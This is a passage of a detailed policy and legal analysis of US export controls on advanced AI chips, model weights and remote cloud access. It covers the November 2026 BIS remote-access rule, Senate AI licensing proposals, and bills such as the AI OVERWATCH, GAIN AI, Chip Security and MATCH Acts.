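### The proposal to identify cloud customers

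Meanwhile, in January 2024, the Biden administration's Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies, and foreign firms that resell their services, verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

Commerce based this proposal on IEEPA, which covers services, so the department did not have to show that renting was an export. The proposed rule was mainly a way to collect information, although it would also have let the department restrict particular customers' accounts. It would have done little about a company like Megaspeed, which owned its chips, was not an American provider and may not have been a reseller of one.

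The administration left office in January 2025 without issuing a final version, and President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the reports on AI training.

BIS later put a similar duty into its conditions for certain chip sales to China. These conditions, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, require the buyer to screen its customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. BIS did not need new authority, because the buyer had to accept the conditions to get the chips.

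### The rule of November 2026

The November rule uses the same idea on a much larger scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an "interim final rule", which is in force while the public comments on it. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Commerce cited ECRA as its reason for not seeking comments beforehand (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

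The rule adds a section, 744.24, to the regulations on end uses. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips and computers if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), such as China. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States, although Johnson described the rule as covering data centres in countries under US arms embargoes.

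This design avoids the question that the House bill tries to settle. BIS regulates the shipment of the chip to the data centre, which is plainly an export, and treats the planned rental as a use that is forbidden without a BIS licence. It therefore does not have to claim that a Chinese company imports a chip when it logs in. The rule is an end-use control, like those BIS already applied to missile and nuclear work under ECRA.

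BIS's existing rule on foreign products extends the control to chips made in Taiwan. The control also applies to foreign-made servers that contain a covered chip, however small the chip's share of the server's value. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls this a "see-through" provision, because exporters cannot use the usual exception for foreign goods with little American content.

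"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking questions. Under the rule, data centres and chip exporters are also expected to look into who owns and controls their customers. The rule covers computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" a Chinese company, directly or indirectly, which should cover a rental through a shell company in Singapore if the data centre's operator knows who controls the shell company.

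BIS will decide licence applications case by case. It was stricter in October 2023, when its default was to refuse to let companies with Chinese parents buy advanced chips anywhere in the world. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to rent chips that it could not have bought.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered that they do not pose the same threat. A Chinese shopping site can therefore keep renting chips to recommend products. But the same chips can train a language model, so the data centre's operator will need some way to tell which use a customer is making of them.

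A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule also formally repealed the control on model weights.

### How many chips reach the threshold

Computing power is "significant" under the rule if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The version of Nvidia's H100 that companies use in large clusters performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. BIS's method does not count the doubled speed that Nvidia also advertises, which depends on skipping zeros in the data. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,824 gives 758.3, so 759 of these chips exceed the threshold. It takes about 990 of the slower H100s that fit a standard server slot, or about 330 of the newer B200s, which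 each have a TPP of about 36,000.

The threshold appears to apply to the computing power that a data centre provides to restricted customers, not to its total computing power. For example, an operator in Japan with 10,000 H100s could rent 500 of them to a company in Shanghai without a licence under section 744.24, because it would be providing about 7.9 million TPP. It would need a licence to rent the company 1,000, which provide about 15.8 million.

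The operator could try renting the same company 400 chips in Tokyo and another 400 in Osaka, about 12.7 million TPP in total. Operators must count "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the two sites run separately, each stays under the limit. The firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects for industry comments.

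TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long the rental lasts. A customer could therefore stay within it by renting fewer chips for longer. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100. That cluster was 2.7 times the threshold, and the training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or just under two months. A cluster of 758 chips, just within the limit, could have done the same work in about five months if it ran as efficiently. Leading laboratories now use far larger clusters, so the threshold would still hold back a company trying to match them, but it would not prevent the company from training a capable smaller model.

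### Chips that are already in place

An export control normally applies when an item moves, which makes it hard to control chips already in a data centre. An operator might buy chips for Japanese customers and rent them to a Chinese company a year later. BIS relies on its regulations' definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. When the operator's rentals to restricted customers pass the threshold, BIS treats the chips as having a new end use. The operator then needs a licence even though the chips have not moved, and even if it had no part in the original export.

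This is the most doubtful step in the rule. An operator could argue that its chips have the same use as before, running programs for paying customers, and that only the customer is new. BIS could reply that the regulations also count a change of end user as a transfer. But treating the renter as the chip's "user" would make it harder for BIS to maintain that renting is merely a service. BIS avoids some of this difficulty by treating the data centre's business of supplying Chinese companies as the end use. A court might accept that, though it stretches the idea of a transfer further than a sale to a second owner does.

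Rentals that were already running on 19 November are even harder to describe as transfers, because neither the use nor the user has changed. The rule gives operators above the threshold 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, "or face future export restrictions". This warning suggests that an operator's main risk is losing access to new chips. BIS may have chosen that wording because it was unsure it could punish an operator for continuing. Morrison Foerster consider some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

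Even so, the threat could work, because a data centre that cannot buy new chips soon falls behind its competitors. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned its customers that the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

### Did BIS need a new law?

McCormick argued that the bill was needed because Chinese companies could train AI models on advanced chips and BIS had "no authority to require a license". Lawler said that physical export controls did not apply to remote access, so China could sidestep them. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House select committee on China and a co-sponsor of the House bill, wanted the law to treat cloud computing "just like physical chips".

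They were right that BIS had no clear power to license access as such, but went too far if they meant that BIS could do nothing about it. The November rule relies on powers that ECRA gave BIS in 2018, and BIS could have issued something similar in 2022, when it first restricted the chips. The rule describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". Moolenaar himself welcomed the rule as a step towards closing loopholes, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

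Part of the delay may have been due to reluctance at the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally drafts such rules itself and then consults other departments. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on technology and security at the State Department, called the change unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to act. TechSpot reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also complained that Commerce was blocking action on Megaspeed and chip exports.

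### Objections to controlling remote access

Cloud companies worry mainly about how much the House bill could cover. Latham & Watkins warn that it could substantially expand the EAR and the cost of complying with them. AI chips prompted the bill, but BIS could use it for many other kinds of equipment and software. If it did, companies that sell online software could no longer rely on the 2014 opinion, and might have to check whether each foreign customer needed a licence. The firm advises them to plan for losing access to cloud services while an application is pending. The risk finding reduces this problem only if the Secretary uses it sparingly.

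Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, opposed tight export controls in general, arguing that American companies competing abroad would help to hold back their Chinese rivals. By the same reasoning, a customer who could not rent American chips in Malaysia would turn to Chinese chips, and the Chinese suppliers would use the revenue to improve them. This concern is reasonable for ordinary business customers but weaker for a leading Chinese laboratory, which rents American chips because it cannot get enough good ones at home and may become a better competitor by using them.

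There is also a security argument for allowing some rentals. A data centre operator can cut off a customer in minutes and can see roughly how much computing power the customer uses, whereas the United States has little control over a chip once it reaches China. Renting may therefore be the safer way to supply a customer whose work seems harmless. Case-by-case licensing allows such rentals, provided BIS decides quickly enough for the licence to be useful.

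Checking customers is difficult under either approach. A data centre operator can ask for company records, but a Chinese group can rent through a local firm with no obvious link to it. To find out whether the customer is really running a recommender system, the operator might have to inspect its work more closely than customers would like, including banks and hospitals that have good reasons to keep their data private.

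### What the bill would still add

The largest remaining gap is inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. An American company that installs chips in Virginia and rents them to a laboratory in Shanghai does none of these. Under the November rule, the company could therefore still rent the laboratory 5,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence, while a provider would need one to rent it 1,000 in Japan. The House bill would let BIS control both rentals, because its definition covers foreign users who are in a different place from the chip.

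American data centres may be a less attractive loophole, because the government knows where they are and can demand their records. But treating them differently is hard to justify on security grounds, because the model that the Shanghai laboratory trains will be just as capable if the chips are in Virginia.

The bill would also give BIS firmer authority over chips that foreign data centres already own. BIS could require a licence for remote access itself, without having to argue that a chip had been transferred when it had not moved. It could regulate rentals of any size, as well as remote access to other items, such as specialised design software that a foreign company uses online. It could also bar a company that had broken the rules from using controlled items over a network, as well as from exporting them.

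Like the ENFORCE Act, the bill would not require BIS to use any of these powers, which is a serious limitation if McGuire is right about how the November rule came about.

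## Senate plans that joined export controls to wider AI regulation

The House bills on AI models and remote access would have amended ECRA and left BIS to issue the licences. Some senators preferred to regulate the most advanced models at home, with export controls as one part of that regulation. If the government can stop a company from releasing a model to anyone, it doesn't have to show that the company is exporting it. This approach therefore avoids much of the argument about whether log-ins and cloud services involve exports, but it raises other objections because it also restricts Americans who deal only with other Americans.

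Senators put forward four plans of this kind between September 2023 and December 2024. Only the last was a bill.

### Blumenthal and Hawley's framework

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Blumenthal's office published a framework that proposed an independent body to license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The body could audit the company.

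The senators devoted one sentence to exports, urging Congress to use "export controls, sanctions, and other legal restrictions" to limit transfers of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights violations. They did not define "advanced", name an agency to handle exports or choose a statute.

The choice of statute matters because each of these tools has limits, which the framework did not address. Sanctions usually rest on IEEPA, whose exemption for informational materials may protect model weights. The exemption would be most likely to limit controls imposed for human rights reasons. Ordinary export controls exclude most published software. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that even the domestic licence would first need a definition of its key elements.

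### The framework on extreme risks

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a narrower plan with a definite threshold. They sent it to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group as a "starting point for discussion" and asked the public for comments, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office.

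The plan covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI. A model also had to be either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The plan, reprinted in the policy archive AGORA as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), would have applied at three stages. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would report big customers and vet them, especially foreign ones. Developers would notify the government before training a model, protect it from theft, and then need a licence to release it.

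The licence would have tiers. A low-risk model could be open to everyone, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers. Although the senators did not propose export controls as such, the tiers could have had a similar effect, because an official who decides who may have a model can exclude a Chinese military laboratory.

They did not specify who that official would be. One option was the Commerce Department, acting through its standards institute and BIS. The others were the Energy Department, a new agency, or a body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments review foreign purchases of American companies for security risks.

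The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers advanced AI a possible threat to human survival, wrote in its comments that it was "heartened" by the plan (MIRI, 2024). But officials could have refused a licence only over biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear risks. If a model might escape its developer's control, they could not have refused it a licence on that ground alone.

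### The working group's roadmap

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group consisted of Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. In May 2024, after nine forums with more than 150 experts, it published its conclusions in the *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024). The roadmap is a list of requests to Senate committees, and it imposes no controls and sets no threshold.

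The group asked committees to work out "when, or if, export controls should be placed on powerful AI systems". It said BIS already had "broad and exclusive authority" over exports of critical technologies, including software. The ENFORCE Act's sponsors had introduced their bill a week earlier on the premise that BIS lacked clear authority over AI systems. The senators' description was closer to the law, though they too wanted committees to investigate whether BIS needed new powers.

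A second request went much further, asking committees to consider when a model would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, using approaches like the Energy Department's treatment of "Restricted Data". That category covers information about nuclear weapons, which is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. If Congress applied the same rule to AI, a company could train a model and then be legally barred from selling it, publishing it or showing it to staff who lack security clearances.

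Classification might get around the exemption for informational materials, because the exemption does not protect acts that the espionage laws forbid. But it would severely test the First Amendment. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. No higher court decided whether the government can classify information that private people discover for themselves.

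The group also preferred to regulate models by what they can do, and would use a proxy such as training compute only where tests were inadequate. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the document, and *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) noted criticism of its lack of detail. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, suggested carrying out the roadmap by passing the ENFORCE Act, with changes to stop developers from avoiding it by publishing their models' weights. Civil-liberties groups had wanted Congress to protect the publication of weights.

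### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Romney and his colleagues, joined by Democrat Maggie Hassan, turned their framework into a bill on 19 December 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, separate from BIS and under its own Senate-confirmed official. The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. Commerce could recommend changes to the definition every two years, but only Congress could make them.

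A developer would have had to test a covered model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and send the office the results. The office could then have reviewed the model within 90 days and prohibited its deployment if the developer had not done enough to reduce those risks. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. Other breaches would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

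The office would have measured risk against a baseline of what a person could do without access to a covered model. This partly addressed industry's complaint about the ENFORCE Act that nobody had agreed on what to compare a model with. The baseline would have risen as smaller models improved, because it included what a person could do with models that were not covered.

The office would also have required chip sellers and cloud companies that deal with foreign persons to record each customer's name, owners, internet address and where the product would be used, and to report any deal that might threaten national security. Commerce had proposed similar identity checks for cloud companies in January 2024 under IEEPA, and the bill would have given them a firmer legal basis. But it gave the office no power to block a customer. A Shanghai laboratory that answered honestly could have kept renting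 chips, so this part of the bill would not have closed the gap in BIS's authority over renting.

The bill would have required owners of very large data centres to report their facilities' locations. The reporting threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips, counting 16-bit operations. Running at full speed, a centre of that size would pass the threshold for a covered model in less than 12 days.

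### How far the bill avoided the legal obstacles

The bill would have been a free-standing law, so neither the exemption for informational materials nor BIS's exclusion for published software would have applied. Its definition of "deploy" expressly includes releasing an open-source model, and it dealt with open-weight models more directly than any other proposal of 2023 or 2024.

The bill dealt less well with sales abroad. A covered model had to be "accessible to users in the United States", so, read literally, the bill would not have applied if an American company trained a model above the threshold and sold the weights only to a bank in Shanghai. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this. The phrase also causes a problem for domestic review, because the office was supposed to review models before their release, when nobody has access to them. A court would probably have read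 the phrase to include models that the developer planned to offer to Americans, which would have allowed the domestic review but still excluded the sale to Shanghai.

It is also unclear whether the definition of "deploy" covers hosted models such as chatbots. To deploy a model is to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" it "outside the custody of the developer". When a customer uses a chatbot, the customer is outside the developer's custody but the model remains within it. The sponsors surely meant to include chatbots, since companies offer most leading models that way.

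The bill also dropped the framework's tiers. The office could either prohibit a model or leave it alone, and would have decided based on the model's safeguards, not its buyers. The bill would not have stopped a developer from selling an approved model to a Chinese laboratory, so BIS would still have needed its own authority to block the sale. The bill did address theft, which export licences cannot control, by requiring developers to meet federal cybersecurity standards for protecting their weights.

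### Cost, competition and speech

Critics of licensing argue that it protects large companies, which can afford lawyers and testing teams, from smaller rivals. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called the Blumenthal–Hawley framework "a strong and positive step", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, which also supported licensing. His praise does not prove that Microsoft wanted a barrier against competitors, but it is unlikely to reassure people who suspect so. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the licensing body's staff to keep companies from capturing it. These rules address favouritism but not the cost of applying. Their example of GPT-4 would also have become outdated, since many smaller developers matched that model within two years.

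Romney's group relied on the high threshold to spare smaller companies. At 40 per cent efficiency, 10^26 operations take about 70 million hours of H100 time, which costs some $140 million at $2 an hour, so a company that reaches the threshold can also afford an evaluation. The bill also stated that new rules should "not bar new entrants".

But its definition of a developer included anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model. A start-up that spent a few thousand dollars adapting a large open-weight model and offered the result to customers would apparently have had to run the full evaluation itself. The sponsors could have avoided this by exempting small modifications.

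A high threshold also lets capable models through. Even if DeepSeek's chips had run at their top 8-bit speed throughout, the 2.8 million chip-hours it reported for its V3 model would come to about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. An American laboratory that trained a model as efficiently could have released it without any review, whatever the model could do. The working group preferred to look at capabilities because of this weakness.

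Others feared that reviews would slow American companies down while Chinese ones caught up. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, the sponsors pointed to the 90-day limit and a "presumption of approval". The bill doesn't contain that phrase, but it may have had a similar effect, because it banned the deployment only of models that the reviewing office had already prohibited. A developer could apparently have released a model the day after submitting its test results. If the model was open-weight, a prohibition 90 days later would have been useless. Commerce could have fixed this by regulation, since the bill let it set timelines.

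Neither of the group's press releases mentions free speech. If publishing weights is speech, a review that can end in a ban is a prior restraint, and unlike an export licence, it restricts what Americans may publish to each other. The bill still compares well with export licensing on this point because it listed the risks that could justify a ban, required the office to explain its decision and, unlike ECRA, did not exempt the office from ordinary judicial review.

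The deadlines were weaker than they looked because the 90 days ran from the office's "acceptance" of a notice, a term the bill did not define, and a second review and an appeal to the Commerce Secretary could take 90 days each. The film-censorship rules in *Freedman* require the government to go to court to defend a ban, but the bill did not. The bill apparently did not make developers wait, which was its worst flaw as a security measure but would have been the government's best defence in a speech case.

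### What became of the plans

The bill lapsed 15 days after it was introduced, which left no time to pass it. The American Institute of Physics's legislative tracker, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), lists the bill's introduction as the only action. Romney, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate the day the bill lapsed.

On 29 January 2025, as DeepSeek's success alarmed investors and politicians, Hawley introduced a far blunter bill, S. 321, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025). It would have banned all exports of AI technology and intellectual property to China, and all imports from it, with no licences and no threshold. The ban used ECRA's penalties and its definition of an export but did not depend on ECRA's powers, so the exemption for informational materials would not have limited it. The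 bill also had no exception for published software.

The bill's definition of AI covers any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which is broad enough to include spreadsheets. The bill also counts cloud computing as technology, so it would have applied to a service that BIS does not control. It would have barred Americans from doing AI research with any Chinese university, and permanent residents who did so could have been fined and deported.

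404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* reported that downloading a Chinese model could bring up to 20 years in prison. That is a fair reading of the bill's import ban, but the penalty applies only to wilful violations. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the outlet that the bill was "a broad attack on the very idea of scientific dialogue" with China. According to TechSpot, Hawley argued that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States". His bill avoided the gaps in export law by banning nearly everything, including the exchanges between researchers that have the best claim to constitutional protection. LegiScan shows no action on the bill since it was referred to the Judiciary Committee.

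Hawley and Blumenthal returned to their original idea in September 2025 with S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced models and would bar their deployment in "interstate or foreign commerce" until they met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). That wording could cover sales abroad without relying on export law.

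A year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other senators were negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to make safety standards binding and let states go further (ARI 2026). President Trump still opposed regulation, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little sign of agreement. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has also published a framework for catastrophic AI risks.

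## Bills on AI chips, from licence reporting to limits on sales

Unlike the Senate's plans for AI models, bills on AI chips rarely needed to create new powers, because BIS could already require a licence for almost any sale of an advanced chip to China. Congress first tried to find out how BIS was using that power, and later tried to stop it from approving certain sales.

### Reports on licences

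In December 2023 the House select committee on China published nearly 150 recommendations under the title *Reset, Prevent, Build*. The committee called for general controls on AI, which the ENFORCE Act later tried to make possible, and for tariffs on older types of Chinese chips. Export controls do little about these older chips because China can make them itself.

The same month, Representative Ronny Jackson introduced H.R. 6614, which dealt only with reporting. ECRA keeps licence applications confidential, so most members of Congress could not tell how often BIS let blacklisted Chinese companies buy American goods. The bill would have required the Commerce Department to report on those applications, including the buyer, item, value and decision. The House passed it on 9 September 2024, the same day as the Remote Access Security Act. The House also passed H.R. 7151, which was meant to speed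 up decisions on which companies to blacklist, and H.R. 6606, which would have revised ECRA's statement of policy. All four bills lapsed in the Senate.

Jackson introduced a new version in 2025, H.R. 1316, which both chambers passed and President Trump signed that August. The law requires an annual report but does not restrict any sale. The report covers only blacklisted buyers, so BIS need not report a licence to sell chips to a Chinese internet company that is not blacklisted. No other proposal from 2023 or 2024 covered here has become law, even in a later version.

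Congress can also get that information through ECRA, which lets the committees that oversee BIS ask for individual applications. A committee may publish them if it decides that secrecy is against the national interest. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released information about Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications for China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

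### The GAIN AI Act

The next proposal, the GAIN AI Act, was about who should get chips first when there are not enough. The Congressional Record's *SA 3714* (2025), from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed adding it to the defence bill for fiscal 2026. The two senators also introduced it separately that November, with Chuck Schumer and Tom Cotton among the co-sponsors. The US Senate's *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025) would have required companies seeking a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China or another country of concern to certify that American buyers had priority. For example, if Nvidia wanted to sell 50,000 chips to a company in Shanghai while an American university was waiting for 500, it would have had to offer the university its chips first.

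Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers in order to serve foreign ones, and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. If that was true, the certificate would have been a small burden on the company. But when a chip is sold out for months, no seller can honestly certify that Americans have all they want, so the bill would have effectively banned sales of that chip to foreign customers.

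The Senate passed the measure as part of its defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version in December 2025. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A year later, Nvidia's chief executive gave the bill's main idea as one of his own principles, writing in testimony to the Senate that America should "always have access to the most advanced chips first" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

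### The H200 rule

While Congress was dropping the GAIN AI Act, the administration was loosening the controls. Since October 2023 BIS had presumed it would refuse licences to sell top AI chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, and in January 2026 BIS published a rule to consider such sales case by case. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is 15,824, the same as the H100's and nearly seven times that of the H20 (2,368), the slower chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under the earlier rules.

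Under BIS's conditions, a seller must show that American customers have enough chips and that production for China will not take up factory capacity they need. It may ship China no more than half the computing power that it sells in the United States. Senator Jim Banks's office claims in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that these conditions adopted the core principles of the GAIN AI Act. That is fair as far as supply is concerned, but an agency can change its own rule much more easily than Congress can change a law.

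The administration also wanted a 25 per cent fee from the exporters, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. This was the most legally doubtful part of the arrangement, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids charging for licence applications. The administration used an import tariff instead. Companies bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States, pay 25 per cent, and then send them on to China. A court might still treat the tariff as a charge on exports, but the companies that pay it have little reason to risk their licences by suing.

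BIS granted licences in May 2026, and in the second quarter H200 sales to China brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). By December Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed chips. Such limited sales weaken the arguments of both the critics who feared that the H200 would greatly strengthen Chinese laboratories and the supporters who hoped that it would keep those laboratories dependent on American hardware.

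### The Overwatch Act

Mast and six other Republicans introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump's announcement. It would order BIS to require licences for chips and make those licences very hard to grant, whereas the ENFORCE Act left licensing to BIS's discretion.

The US House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as BIS's own rules do, and some with a lower TPP. It also covers chips with fast memory, including the H20. Each sale to a buyer that is based in China or has a Chinese parent company would need its own BIS licence. At least 30 days before approving a licence, BIS would have to send the application and several certifications to two committees of Congress.

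Some of these certifications would be almost impossible to give honestly. BIS would have to certify that the sale will not harm America's advantage over China in total installed computing power. Every chip sold to China adds to China's total, so no sale could qualify if the test is read literally. BIS would also have to certify that there is enough of every major component, such as high-bandwidth memory, to meet all American demand. A court would probably not enforce these tests, because the bill puts them in a part of ECRA that is exempt from ordinary judicial review, so Congress would have to respond itself if BIS certified sales too easily.

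Under the bill, Congress could stop a licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. This power is weak, although Tom's Hardware calls it a veto, because the President could veto the resolution and presumably would if the administration wanted to approve the sale. Congress has had a similar procedure for foreign arms sales for decades and has never blocked one that way. It could not give itself a stronger veto, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overrule the executive only by passing a law.

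Banks introduced a Senate version in April 2026 with two Republicans and three Democrats, including Warren. The US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) drops the joint resolution but adds an outright ban on the best chips, defined as those with a TPP of 21,000 or more or an equivalent density. An H200 is below that limit and would still be eligible for a licence, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, the B200, would not, because its TPP is about 36,000. For any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026, the limit falls to 4,800. Nvidia had twice designed chips for China to fit just under BIS's thresholds, and the lower limit would stop it from doing the same with a new chip rated at 20,999.

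Both versions would cancel existing licences and block new ones until the government had sent Congress a strategy on AI and China. The strategy would have to address whether China would do less to develop its own chips if it could buy American ones, which is the main factual dispute about chip sales. Nvidia's case for selling rests largely on the claim that it would. The bills set no deadline for the strategy, so the freeze could last as long as officials took to write it.

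The bills would also let American cloud companies that qualify as a "trusted United States person" send chips to their own data centres in most other countries without the usual licences. To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, meet security standards, and be no more than 10 per cent owned by people or firms based in countries of concern.

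### The Chip Security Act

Licences do not stop smugglers, so the Chip Security Act, which Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to include a way to check their location. Exporters would have to tell the government if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, Roll Call reported.

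One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server. The server sends a message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres to the north. A slow reply is weaker evidence, since the network may simply be busy. The test also does not show who is using the chip, so it could expose a company that moved chips from Malaysia to China, but not one that kept them in Malaysia and rented them to a Chinese laboratory.

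BIS could already make such checks a condition of an export licence. The Act would require it to act, although some drafts left it considerable discretion. Under an amendment by Representative Bill Huizenga, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, the mechanism would have to be technically feasible and cost-effective, and the Commerce Secretary would first have to consult industry and experts in privacy and hardware security.

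The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a campaign to keep the Act out of the defence bill. It argued that even the appearance of government control over American chips would make foreign buyers distrust them. Some evidence supports this. In July 2025, two months after Cotton introduced his bill, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained tracking functions or a backdoor. Nvidia denied that it did and argued publicly against building such functions into chips.

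Nvidia has since moved closer to its critics' position. It now has software, Fleet Intelligence, that can track processors for government audits, and on 30 November 2026 it announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it, according to Faisal. That makes it harder to argue that tracking would drive customers away, although foreign buyers may mind a supplier's software less than a legal duty to report to the US government.

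### The MATCH Act

China can also make its own chips, but it needs machines from a few companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the MATCH Act with Schumer and others to stop allied companies from selling China equipment that American companies are barred from selling there. The US government would first try to persuade the allies to adopt matching controls. If they did not, it would apply American controls to their companies' machines.

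BIS already has a legal basis for this in its rules on foreign products made with American technology, but the measure faces diplomatic opposition. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print patterns on chips. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The Chinese government warned that this and similar measures would disrupt the world's chip supply. Negotiators softened the bill so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from servicing them.

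### The hearing of 3 December 2026

Supporters decided to attach all three bills to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. In June, FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) asked Congress to include five measures, arguing that China was catching up through smuggling, rented chips, its own production, and "distillation", which means training a model on a rival model's answers. Banks got the Overwatch Act into the Senate's bill in July. By late September Republicans had agreed to include the other two, but the defence bill had been delayed until after the November elections.

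Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has been suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China.

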